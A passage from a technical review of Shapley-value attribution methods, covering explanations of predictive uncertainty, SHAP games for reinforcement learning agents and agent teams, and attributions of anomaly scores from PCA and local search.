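Watson and colleagues therefore use expected entropy in all their experiments, with DeepSHAP for neural networks and TreeSHAP for boosted trees. This is ordinary SHAP with h in place of the prediction, so in practice the redesigned game is the same as the reused one. Iversen and colleagues did essentially the same thing when they ran KernelSHAP on a network's variance output. Watson and colleagues' good results, including those of their planted tests, are evidence for standard SHAP on an uncertainty score. They don't show how well local entropy would work, and the theorem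 on conditional independence doesn't apply to the attributions in these experiments.

In one of two illustrative experiments, the researchers trained networks to distinguish handwritten digits that people often confuse, such as 4 and 9. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the model's epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 increased it. In the other experiment, a language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. One source of its uncertainty was a sentence in which the reviewer said that the film was not great cinema but that they had enjoyed it. Both results are plausible, but the researchers had no correct attributions to compare them with.

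Watson and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for the attributions. They train the model on half the data, calculate a feature's attributions on the other half, and take an interval that contains, for example, the middle 90 per cent of those attributions. The feature's attribution for a new case from the same population will fall in the interval at least 90 per cent of the time. In simulations, the intervals contained between 89.5 and 90.4 per cent of new attributions. A narrow interval around zero suggests that the analyst could drop the feature. But the guarantee holds on average over cases, so it may fail for an unusual group.

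### Shares of variance over all cases

If one averages the variance attributions in the normal example over all cases, Z gets 0 and X gets −1/12. With the sign reversed, these are the shares of variance that each feature explains. As Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, recount, Owen introduced this use of the Shapley value in 2014 for global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. The payoff is the variance of the best prediction that a coalition allows:

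v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

The resulting attributions are known as Shapley effects. They add up to the total variance of the output, unlike the two measures that engineers had traditionally used. An input's main effect is the variance it explains alone, and its total effect is the variance left unexplained when all the other inputs are known. Let f = x1 + x1·x2, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The output then has a variance of 2, half of it from x1 alone and half from the interaction:

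| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total effect | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Main effects leave out the interaction, and total effects count it twice. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that main effects add up to at most the variance and total effects to at least the variance, which makes it hard to judge which input matters more. Owen proved that when the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so it lies between the main effect and the total effect.

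Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, found empirically that main and total effects can mislead when inputs are dependent, even if an analyst uses both. They recommended Shapley effects instead and developed a sampling algorithm to estimate them.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives a theoretical case for this recommendation. An earlier extension of variance analysis to dependent inputs could give an input negative importance, and it failed when some combinations of inputs never occur. For example, a model of a sea turtle's weight might include whether the turtle is male and whether it is bearing eggs, which can't both be true. Shapley effects exist whenever the output has a finite variance, and they are never negative because an extra input can't, on average, reduce the variance explained.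 In a single case, an extra input can make the outcome less certain, so local attributions can have either sign.

Shapley effects give credit to inputs that the model ignores. If f = x1, and x1 and x2 are normal with correlation ρ, then x2 receives a share of ρ²/2, which is about 40 per cent at a correlation of 0.9. Janzing and colleagues' binary example shows the same behaviour under conditional sampling. Owen and Prieur consider it reasonable because, if each of two inputs completely determines the other, any function of one is also a function of the other, so they should be equally important. This reasoning suits someone deciding which quantity to measure better than someone checking which inputs the model uses.

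A more important limitation here is that these shares explain why the output varies from case to case, not why the model is unsure about a particular case. In the normal example, Z gets no share, although it alone determines the noise. To detect Z, an analyst would have to calculate the Shapley effects of the variance estimate instead of the prediction. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) connect payoffs for single cases with payoffs for whole populations, including Owen's, which helps distinguish the two questions.

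### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process model learns a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. Its predictions for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, whose spread is usually smaller near the training data. In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) used this distribution to calculate how uncertain an explanation is.

In GP-SHAP, a method by Chau and colleagues, a coalition's payoff is the usual conditional expectation of f. Since f is random, so are the payoffs and the resulting Shapley values. Chau and colleagues prove that for a Gaussian process these Shapley values follow a joint normal distribution, and they derive formulas for its means, variances and correlations. An analyst therefore doesn't have to draw many functions from the model and run SHAP on each.

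They also prove that the mean of a stochastic Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value of the mean payoffs, but that its variance is generally not the Shapley value of the payoffs' variances. The difference can be large, as in the model f = b1·x1 + b2·x2 with independent features that average zero. Suppose that after training each coefficient still has a variance of 1, and that their errors have a correlation of −0.9. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, each feature's attribution equals its coefficient and so has a variance of 1. The prediction b1 + b2 has a variance of only 0.2, because the errors largely offset each other. If the payoff is the variance of the prediction, each feature's Shapley value is 0.1.

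Both features thus have very uncertain attributions but contribute little to the uncertainty of the prediction. GP-SHAP measures the uncertainty of the attributions, so an analyst who wants to know which features make the prediction uncertain needs the variance game instead.

Chau and colleagues illustrate GP-SHAP with a model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. For one patient, two measurements had similar average attributions, but the attribution for one of them, the tumour's "worst fractal dimension", was much less certain. A bar chart of ordinary SHAP values would not have shown this difference.

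They also account for the error that arises when software evaluates only a sample of coalitions. On data about California house values, this error was about the same for every feature, while the uncertainty from the Gaussian process varied between features. More data and more coalitions generally reduced both.

The number of coalitions GP-SHAP must handle still doubles with each added feature. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids this doubling for one class of models. A FANOVA Gaussian process represents f as a sum of components, one for each subset of the features. With two features, these are a constant, a function of x1, a function of x2 and an interaction. The components are uncorrelated, and all but the constant average zero.

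Mohammadi and colleagues define a coalition's payoff as the sum of all components that use only features in the coalition. The Shapley value then has a simple form in which every component divides equally among its features:

φ_i = Σ over T containing i of f_T(x_T) / |T|

This sum still has exponentially many terms, but the model's structure provides a shortcut. The similarity function behind each component is a product of one-feature functions, with a scaling factor that depends only on how many features the component has. The calculation therefore reduces to sums of products over all groups of a given size, which Newton's identities provide without listing the groups. For three numbers a, b and c, for example, the sum over pairs is:

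ab + ac + bc = ½ [ (a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²) ]

The computation time for one case grows in proportion to the number of training cases and the square of the number of features. In tests with 500 training cases and 22 features, the algorithm took 0.62 seconds, compared with over 2,600 seconds for a program that enumerated the subsets. At 25 features the enumeration hadn't finished after five hours, while the new algorithm handled 100 features in a few seconds. The results are exact and include the variances of the attributions.

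These variances can be used to calculate the probability that one feature matters more than another. Mohammadi and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of buildings' energy needs, where two features had similar average attributions but one attribution was far less certain. Ranking those features by their averages alone would suggest more precision than the model supports.

Their second algorithm calculates global shares of variance equally fast. Its payoff is the sum of the variances of the components within a coalition, which is Owen's game when the features are independent. The first algorithm gives the uncertainty of the explanation and the second explains variation across cases, so neither attributes the model's uncertainty about a single case. The speed depends on the FANOVA structure, so an analyst with a different model would have to replace or approximate it.

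### Forecasts with several steps

All the payoffs above treat the outcome as a single quantity. A forecast of electricity demand for each of the next 12 periods has 12 outcomes, and errors in neighbouring periods tend to go together. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, define three levels of games for outputs Y_1 to Y_T:

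- The marginal games use the entropy of each output separately, H(Y_t | x).
- The sequential games use the entropy of each output once the earlier ones are known, H(Y_t | Y_1, …, Y_(t−1), x).
- The joint game uses the entropy of the whole forecast, H(Y_1, …, Y_T | x).

At each level, the payoff averages the entropy over the missing features, as in Watson and colleagues' expected-entropy game, so a positive attribution means that a feature makes the forecast more uncertain than average. Like Watson and colleagues, Koenen and colleagues chose this payoff because the alternative would require a distribution for every coalition.

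The chain rule of entropy splits the joint entropy of a forecast into one term per step. For two outputs, H(Y_1, Y_2) = H(Y_1) + H(Y_2 | Y_1). Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's sequential attributions, one for each term, add up to its joint attribution. A planner can therefore see at which steps a feature affects the uncertainty of the whole forecast.

If the outputs are independent given the features, the marginal attributions also add up to the joint one. In general, the sum of a feature's marginal attributions minus its joint attribution measures how the feature affects the total correlation between outputs, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

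A feature can alter only the correlation ρ between two normal outputs, each with a variance of 1. Each output has an entropy of 1.42 nats whatever the correlation is, and their joint entropy is 2.84 + ½ ln(1 − ρ²). If the feature raises ρ from 0 to 0.9, the joint entropy falls by −½ ln(0.19), or about 0.83 nats. Marginal attributions miss this change. The sequential games assign all of it to the second output, because knowing the first now reduces the variance of the second from 1 to 0.19. Reversing the order would assign the change to the other output, so sequential attributions make sense only if the outputs have a natural order, such as time.

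Risk can rise even when joint entropy falls. In this example, joint entropy falls but the variance of the sum of the two outputs rises from 2 to 3.8, because high values now tend to coincide. A utility that must buy enough fuel for both periods therefore faces more uncertainty about the total. It would do better to explain the variance of the total, which needs only one payoff.

Koenen and colleagues first tested the hierarchy on an artificial forecast with four outputs and four features whose roles they had set. One feature affected only the mean and received zero at every level, as it should. Another, which affected only the correlations, received zero at the marginal level but made the largest negative contribution at the sequential level. They calculated the entropies directly from the known distribution, so the test confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't show whether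 it works with a learned model.

They then trained NGBoost, a boosting method that predicts a full probability distribution, to forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the joint entropy but strongly increased the dependence between blocks, a combination that can leave the daily total hard to predict. Across the test data, whether the day was a working day had a large effect on the predicted number of rentals but little effect on the joint uncertainty. The opposite was true for morning temperature and humidity, so an explanation of the prediction would have been a poor guide to the uncertainty.

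The last demonstration compares two models of electricity demand. Koenen and colleagues trained DeepAR, a neural network that forecasts one step at a time, on the data. They used Chronos-T5, a large pretrained forecasting model, without further training. To keep the calculation manageable, they grouped 87 inputs into six players: the hour, the weekday, the month and three stretches of the preceding week. This let them evaluate all 64 coalitions, drawing 1,000 possible forecasts for each completed input.

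DeepAR and Chronos-T5 were about equally accurate, with mean absolute errors of 0.127 and 0.130. But attributions for dependence made up a much larger share of the combined attributions for dependence and joint entropy in Chronos-T5 than in DeepAR. Koenen and colleagues propose using this share to diagnose how much joint structure a forecaster has learned.

The attributions measure how a case's dependence differs from the average, so a model whose dependence between periods was strong but the same in every case would have a share of zero. A high share also doesn't show that the dependence is realistic. The size of the difference is uncertain too, because it depends on the method used to estimate entropy from sampled forecasts. One method estimates each output's distribution separately and then assumes that the dependence between outputs has the form of a normal distribution. Another uses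 the distances between neighbouring samples without that assumption, but it becomes unreliable with many outputs. The two methods agreed closely for DeepAR and diverged substantially for Chronos-T5, whose forecasts follow more complicated distributions.

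## Games designed for reinforcement learning agents

Standard SHAP applied to a value function averages the expected returns of an agent that observes everything, so it ignores how the agent would act if a feature were missing. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) designed a game in which the agent must act without the missing features. They call their framework SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Their 2025 paper extends it to three games, which explain the agent's actions, the return it achieves and the return someone predicts for it.

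### Value functions as predictors

Beechey and colleagues illustrate their argument with a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, and the two top squares are goals. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal adds 10, so without discounting the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The agent observes its x- and y-coordinates, and its best move is always north.

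The agent spends equal time in the bottom and middle rows, so someone who knows neither coordinate would predict a return of 8.5. If the agent is in the bottom row, learning y lowers the prediction to 8, and learning x doesn't change it. SHAP on the value function therefore gives y an attribution of −0.5 and x an attribution of 0.

But an agent that didn't know y would still go north and collect 8. Knowing y helps an observer predict the return but doesn't affect the agent's performance. The attribution of −0.5 correctly explains the prediction, and is misleading only if read to mean that y makes the agent perform worse.

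The grid is a special case because the best move never changes, so Beechey and colleagues also generated a random maze with 80 open squares. They compared attributions of the value function with those of the agent's actual performance, and the two sets of attributions still differed throughout the maze.

### The three payoff functions

Suppose the agent is in state s and the coalition C contains the known features. The payoffs in the three games are:

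Behaviour: v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Prediction: v(C) = E[ V(S) | S_C = s_C ]

Outcome: v(C) = E[ G_t | S_t = s ], where the agent chooses its actions in state s with the behaviour payoffs and follows π in every other state

Here π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, V is an estimate of the value function, and G_t is the return. The behaviour game explains the probability of an action rather than its number, because actions are often numbered arbitrarily. If a traffic controller chooses phase 2 in some states and phase 8 in others, averaging the two numbers gives phase 5, which may be unrelated to either.

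The first two expectations use the steady-state distribution, the share of time an agent following π spends in each state. Suppose a delivery robot observes only that its battery is low. The behaviour payoff for returning to base is the average probability of that action over all low-battery states, weighted by how often the robot visits each one.

Beechey and colleagues justify this average by proving that it is the closest approximation to the original policy. Take any rule g that sets the probability of an action using only the features in C. Its mean squared difference from π is the sum of two parts:

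E[ (π(S, a) − g(S_C, a))² ] = E[ (π(S, a) − m(S_C, a))² ] + E[ (m(S_C, a) − g(S_C, a))² ]

where m is the average of π over the states that share the same known features. The first part is the variation of π among states that g can't tell apart, so no choice of g can reduce it. The second part is zero when g equals m. The same proof shows that the prediction payoff is the closest approximation to V.

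The proof measures closeness in action probabilities, so it does not distinguish a harmless mistake from a fatal one. An agent that had learned to act without a feature might behave much more cautiously. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the agent for each coalition, but training may not converge when features are missing. Even if it does, the new agent has solved a different problem and may act nothing like the original, especially if the original was a poor player. Another option is to replace missing features with a special marker, but an agent that never saw the marker in training would not have learned that it means information is missing.

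Wäldchen, Pokutta and Huber trained agents to play Connect Four with some features hidden. To keep the training stable, they limited how many features could be hidden. Beechey and colleagues object that Shapley values depend on every coalition of features, because a feature's importance may appear only when many others are absent.

In the outcome game, the features stay missing each time the agent returns to state s. In another of their grids, the agent should go east in one corner and north in every other square it visits, and it spends a seventh of its time in the corner. With neither coordinate known, it goes east there with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into a wall, so it needs seven attempts on average to leave the corner, and its return falls from 6 to 0.

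The same grid shows that information can lower the agent's expected return. The square next to the corner shares the corner's y-coordinate, but the correct move there is north. Without information, the agent goes north with probability 6/7 and has an expected return of 6.83. If it learns only y, it considers it more likely that it is in the corner, so it goes north with probability 2/3 and its expected return falls to 6.5. The attributions for this square are about 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y.

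### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues' main example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. The vehicle turns right at the first junction, left at the second, and reaches its destination. Each action has a reward of −1 and arriving has a reward of 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

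Turning left at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally short route. Turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the journey with a return of −1. The vehicle spends half its time at each junction, and either part of the sign is enough to tell it where it is. The payoffs and attributions are:

| | Neither feature known | Either one known | Both known | Attribution to each |
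| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect its return. Reading the sign also reveals that the destination is still far away, which lowers the predicted return. At the second junction, the vehicle uses the sign in the same way, but a random turn would reduce its return by 5 on average. The behaviour attributions are 0.25 at both junctions, so they don't show that only the second sign affects the return.

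These results assume that the vehicle can act on the distance alone. Beechey and colleagues call this vehicle Agent B and compare it with Agent A, which follows the direction and turns at random when it can't see the direction. For Agent A, the direction gets the whole attribution of 5 for the return at the second junction, and the distance gets 0. The two agents drive identically when they can read the whole sign, so nobody could tell them apart in normal traffic.

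The SVERL formulas give Agent B's results even if the vehicle's software never reads the distance, because on this route the direction can be inferred from the distance. Unconditional sampling would give Agent A's results for such a vehicle. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional sampling because unconditional sampling may apply the policy to a state that doesn't exist, such as a sign pointing right with a distance of 2 miles, but they allow either rule.

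### Games where the three explanations differ

Outcome and prediction attributions differ more sharply in tic-tac-toe. An agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the value function is zero in every state. In the position that Beechey and colleagues chose, the agent must block the bottom-centre square or lose. The prediction attributions are zero for all nine squares, since none of them helps to predict a result that never changes. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome attributions, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

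In a version of Mastermind designed for reinforcement learning agents, the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code, where each letter is A or B. Each wrong guess lowers its reward by 1. After each guess, the agent sees how many letters are in the right place and how many are right but in the wrong place. In one example, the code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB.

Before the first guess, the empty bottom row of the board shows that the game has just begun. This row has a large positive attribution for the choice of AA and a large negative one for the predicted return. The expected return here is −1, compared with an average of about −0.63 over all the states the agent visits. The outcome attributions are zero because all first guesses are equally good.

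After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has large positive attributions for the second guess and for the return, because without it the agent might guess a code that the clue rules out. But its attribution for the predicted return is strongly negative, because if no letter had been in the right place, the code could only have been BB and the agent would have been certain to guess correctly.

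The largest example is Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid with two hidden mines. It has about 175,000 states and 16 features, one for each square. Calculating the Shapley values exactly requires evaluating 65,536 coalitions for each state, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit of what is feasible. They estimated the outcome payoffs by playing out many games.

They explain two successive Minesweeper moves by an agent trained with Q-learning, which learns the expected return of each action by trial and error. Several squares reveal one mine, but only the number on one square reveals the other. That square has the highest attribution for both behaviour and outcome. This is fairly good evidence for the method, because the rules of the game determine which square is decisive, independently of the attributions. The prediction attributions are positive for opened squares and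 negative for unopened ones, because a board with more unopened squares is usually riskier.

In the second position, the unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome attributions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues suggested as an explanation that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They needed a second game, the behaviour game, to support this, and it showed that the effect held on average. The explanation did not carry over to the first position, one move earlier. There, seeing one of the mined squares unopened also made the agent more likely to open it, but the square's outcome attribution was not negative. Seeing that square unopened raised the probability of the correct move even more.

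Behaviour attributions for a single action can mislead in a similar way. In one state of another grid, the x-coordinate raised the probability of the best move more than the y-coordinate did, but the two contributed equally to the return. The x-coordinate also raised the probability of the worst move.

### What the design adds and leaves out

The behaviour and prediction games are conditional SHAP with the steady-state distribution as the data. The 2025 paper restates Shapley's axioms for each game and proves that its attributions are the only ones that satisfy them. But Shapley's theorem guarantees this uniqueness for any payoff function, so the proofs don't show that these payoff functions are the right ones.

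The choice of distribution still matters in practice. The background data for the electricity-trading agent described earlier included episodes in which it acted at random, and a steady-state distribution would have left these out. Beechey and colleagues also point out that the SHAP study of an agent controlling traffic lights at a roundabout doesn't specify the distribution it averaged over, so the baseline for its attributions is unclear.

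A drawback is that the steady-state distribution covers only states the agent visits under its own policy. An operator is most likely to want an explanation when something unusual has happened, and the agent may then be in a state that the distribution covers poorly or not at all.

The steady-state distribution also makes it hard to summarise behaviour over many states. For any coalition, the behaviour payoffs average to the overall probability of the action over this distribution. Every marginal contribution, and so every attribution, therefore averages to zero. Attributions for predictions also average to zero. An analyst who wants to know which features generally matter has to use another distribution or average the absolute values of the attributions.

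Only the outcome game differs from conditional SHAP. It requires a simulator or some other way to estimate what would happen if the agent acted differently, whereas the other two games need only the policy or value estimate and a record of the states visited. It also poses a separate estimation problem for every pair of state and coalition. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoid this by training one network to estimate all the returns.

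Because the outcome game hides features in a single state, it may miss features that are essential over time. Suppose an agent driving a train brakes as soon as it sees a red signal, but could brake a second later and still stop in time with no loss of reward. If the signal is hidden only in the first state, the agent sees it in the next one and still stops in time, so the signal's outcome attribution is zero, even though hiding it in every state could cause a crash.

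The 2023 paper has a second outcome game that would detect this. It hides the missing features in every state and then averages the attributions over the steady-state distribution. In the grid where the agent should go east in the corner, this gives attributions of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. The 2025 paper doesn't include this game. It discusses averaging the single-state outcome attributions, but in the train example these are already zero before averaging. The single-state game suits someone asking why a particular decision mattered, but an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed needs the game that hides the feature in every state.

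Continuous actions, such as a price or a steering angle, raise another problem. The probability of any exact value is zero, so Beechey and colleagues explain the average action instead. They assume that the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed variance, and define the payoff as:

v(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ]

They prove that this is the closest approximation to μ, but they don't give an example, because that would require estimating the steady-state distribution over continuous states. This is a significant gap, since many real controllers have continuous actions.

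The average action may also be a bad one. Suppose a policy steers a car left around some obstacles and right around others, and the information about which kind is ahead is missing. With discrete actions, the approximate policy would choose left or right at random, but the average of the continuous steering angles is straight ahead, into the obstacle. An outcome game built on this average would show a crash that the original policy would never cause. Beechey and colleagues leave the details of that game to future work.

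Most of the evidence for SVERL comes from small games in which the attributions match what a person can work out. The taxi example shows how weak this check can be. In this game, the agent drives around a grid to collect a passenger and loses 10 points for attempting a pick-up in the wrong place. The 2023 paper reported that in one state the y-coordinate contributed more than the x-coordinate to the agent's performance, and explained that an agent that knew only x would be more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place.

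In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. In the corrected results, x contributes more. They say their original discussion considered only some of the coalitions but wasn't entirely wrong. Even so, although they designed the method, they had found a convincing explanation for the opposite of their actual result. They now recommend testing such interpretations and call for user studies.

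### Agents as players

When several agents work as a team, an analyst can treat the agents, rather than the features, as the players. The payoff is the team's reward, and each agent's attribution measures how much it contributes to that reward. Dividing a reward among agents is closer to Shapley's original setting than dividing a prediction among features, but the analyst still has to decide what an absent agent does.

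Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tried three replacements for an absent agent's actions: no action, a random action, and the action of a randomly chosen teammate. For each agent, they drew random coalitions, simulated an episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the difference in the team's reward.

In one experiment, three predators chased a faster prey. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, ranking them by attribution gave the same order as ranking them by speed or by how often they caught the prey. For identical predators, the sampled attributions differed from the exact ones by about 5 per cent on average.

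A more useful result came from a game in which six agents harvest apples. Five agents had nearly equal attributions, while the sixth had an attribution close to zero. The researchers watched the game and saw the sixth agent wandering around without collecting anything. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450 units and the other agents' attributions hardly changed. Removing an agent that seems useless tests the explanation directly, and analysts can rarely run such a clean test with features.

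However, the attributions depended heavily on the replacement. In the apple game, doing nothing and copying a teammate gave values that differed by 73.1 units on average, compared with 20.5 units between acting at random and copying a teammate. Five equal contributors to a reward of 450 would get 90 each, so a difference of 73 is large. Heuillet and colleagues prefer replacements that do nothing, because the others can do damage, such as stripping trees so that no more apples grow. But some environments have no "do nothing" action, and in others doing nothing is harmful, as it would be for a driver on a motorway.

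*MACIE* (2025) lets the analyst specify a baseline policy for the absent agents, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which policy is right. No baseline policy is needed if the system can run without the absent agents. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system that selects one of several language-model agents for each task. The payoff for a group of agents is the system's accuracy when only those agents take part. When the system had no memory, the largest agent had the highest attribution everywhere, even where the system selected a smaller agent more often. The largest agent also helped to score the candidates, a contribution that a count of completed tasks would not have included.

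These attributions describe an agent's average contribution over many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions can't explain a single action or episode. Chance events and the other agents' behaviour vary between episodes, so comparing one episode with the agent to one without it reveals little. SVERL's games do explain single decisions, but they treat one agent's features as the players.

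Researchers also use Shapley values to train teams of agents, rather than to explain them. If all agents receive the same team reward, the reward doesn't show whether a particular agent's actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses it by giving each agent a share of the team's expected return. The share is the agent's Shapley value when the payoff of a coalition C is Q(s, a_C), the expected return when the agents in C take their chosen actions in state s. Each agent then adjusts its policy to increase its share. Because learning a separate Q for every coalition would be difficult and unstable, Wang and colleagues train a network to estimate the marginal contributions directly, then average its estimates over a sample of coalitions.

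On the hardest version of a task in which cars must cross junctions without colliding, the method succeeded in 87.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 85.3 per cent for the best alternative. On the easiest version, it succeeded in 93.3 per cent, slightly below the best alternative's 93.7. In a game with three predators, it learned faster than the other methods. Its credits correlated at 0.32 with the predators' closeness to the prey, while no other method exceeded 0.13. Wang and colleagues conclude that the credits are fair, but the correlation is modest and closeness is only a rough measure of contribution.

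Their training procedure requires the agents' shares to add up to the team's return. Many divisions other than the Shapley values also meet this requirement, and the procedure never compares an estimated marginal contribution with what the team would achieve without the agent. The shares may therefore differ from the true Shapley values and still help the agents learn. This is acceptable in training, which aims to improve the team, but an explanation has to describe an existing team accurately.

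Recent work on training has moved towards teams whose members change. *Shapley Machine* (2025) covers teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. It trains each agent's share of the team's value to satisfy the axioms that define Shapley values, instead of calculating those values from the formula. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the axioms to divide a team's value among its agents.

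## Games designed for anomaly scores

Removal rules use normal data to fill in missing features, but anomalies don't resemble normal data. Suppose a pump runs either at idle or at full load, so its pressure, flow and power rise and fall together. One day, at full load, its pressure reading is twice the highest in the training data.

A fixed reference, such as the average of the training data, lies halfway between idle and full load, where the pump never runs, so a good detector would flag it as abnormal. The best replacement also depends on the coalition. If the known features indicate full load, the missing ones should have full-load values. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore argue that the reference should suit both the case and the coalition. The background set that Antwarg and colleagues used for their autoencoders adapts to neither. A 2019 method by Giurgiu and Schumann picks a reference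 for each case but uses the same one for every coalition.

Conditional sampling does adapt to the coalition, but no training case has such a high pressure. A fitted model therefore has to extrapolate, and a method that averages the nearest training cases would use cases with much lower pressure. Takeishi and Kawahara consider it unrealistic to approximate conditional distributions for such points.

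### Exact expectations for principal component analysis

One way to get the conditional distribution is to assume a model that gives a formula for it. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many features by the few directions in which the data vary most. It reconstructs a case by projecting it onto those directions, and the squared reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

As with autoencoders, the feature with the largest error may not be the one at fault. Suppose three sensors' readings, measured from their averages, are always in the ratio 3:1:1 apart from tiny noise. All three should now read 0, but the first fails and reads 11. The closest point with the right ratio is (9, 3, 3), so the squared error is 4 for the failed sensor and 9 for each of the other two.

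Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, addresses this problem with a conditional game. Its payoff is the expected reconstruction error e given the known features, divided by the number of features d:

v(S) = (1/d) E[ e(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The conditional distribution comes from probabilistic PCA, which treats each case as a combination of a few hidden normal variables plus noise. If the matrix W contains the directions and the noise has variance σ², the features follow a normal distribution with covariance C = WWᵀ + σ²I. Given the known features S, the missing features R are also normal, with this mean and covariance:

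m = C_RS C_SS⁻¹ x_S

V = C_RR − C_RS C_SS⁻¹ C_SR

The reconstruction error is a quadratic function of the features, so its expectation depends only on m and V. The expected error equals the error with m in place of the missing features, plus a term for their remaining variance, so the software doesn't need to sample replacement values. There are still 2ᵈ coalitions, so Takeishi samples random feature orders and averages each feature's marginal contributions.

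In the three-sensor example, any single reading fits the ratio, so each sensor alone has a payoff of 0 (ignoring the tiny noise and the constant factor 1/d). The second and third sensors together also have a payoff of 0, because they agree. The first sensor with either of the others has a payoff of 12.1, and all three have 22. The results are:

| | First sensor (failed) | Second sensor | Third sensor |
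| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared reconstruction error | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 11.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The failed sensor now has the largest share because the other two contradict it. With only two sensors there would be no majority, and each would get about half.

Takeishi also found errors attributed to the wrong feature in real data. After he changed one car's weight to the highest in the test data, engine size had the largest reconstruction error. He judged the Shapley values more trustworthy in this case.

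He also considered training a separate PCA for each coalition. This would require many models, and it is unclear how many directions the PCA for a small coalition should have. For example, a PCA with one direction reconstructs any single feature perfectly, so the error for a one-feature coalition would always be zero.

The expectations are exact for the fitted model but may be wrong for the machine. If the pressure is twice the previous maximum, for example, the model extrapolates from the linear relationships it learned from normal data. The formulas also apply only to PCA, which Takeishi and Kawahara regard as too restrictive.

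### The lowest score nearby

Takeishi and Kawahara instead search for suitable replacements. They define a coalition's payoff as the lowest anomaly score within a neighbourhood of the case x when only the missing features may change:

v(S) = min e(y), over points y near x with y_S = x_S

If the pump's pressure is missing, the search can find a normal full-load pressure, which lowers the score. If the pressure is known, the score stays high because no nearby values of flow and power make the case look normal. The neighbourhood keeps the search from reaching a different kind of normal case, such as an idle pump.

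Adding a feature to the coalition gives the search fewer options, so the lowest score can't fall. Every attribution under this definition is therefore zero or positive. The game can show which features make a case anomalous, but not which make it less so. A mitigating fact, like the car accident in Antwarg and colleagues' painkiller example, would not get a negative share.

Choosing a neighbourhood by hand for every case is impractical, so Takeishi and Kawahara replace it with a penalty for moving away from x. The search looks for a local minimum of:

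e(y) + (γ / |R|) × Σ over i in R of (y_i − x_i)² / x_i²

Here R is the set of missing features and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The payoff is the score e at the resulting point, without the penalty. Dividing by x_i² makes the penalty depend on relative changes, so a feature close to zero can hardly move. This is awkward for standardised data, where zero is the average. The revised version of the paper, *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2023), allows other measures of distance. In their tests, varying γ from 0.001 to 10 made little difference.

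A separate search for every coalition would still be too slow, so they use a shortcut that needs only d + 1 searches for d features:

1. Search once with all features free to change, and once with each single feature held fixed.
2. Draw 2d + 2,048 coalitions at random, favouring very small and very large ones.
3. In each coalition, give every missing feature the average of its values from the all-free search and the searches that held one of the coalition's members fixed. Calculate the anomaly score at this point.
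4. Get the attributions from a linear regression on these scores, as in KernelSHAP.

For example, if features 1 and 3 are known, feature 2 gets the average of the values from three searches: one with no features fixed, one with feature 1 fixed and one with feature 3 fixed.

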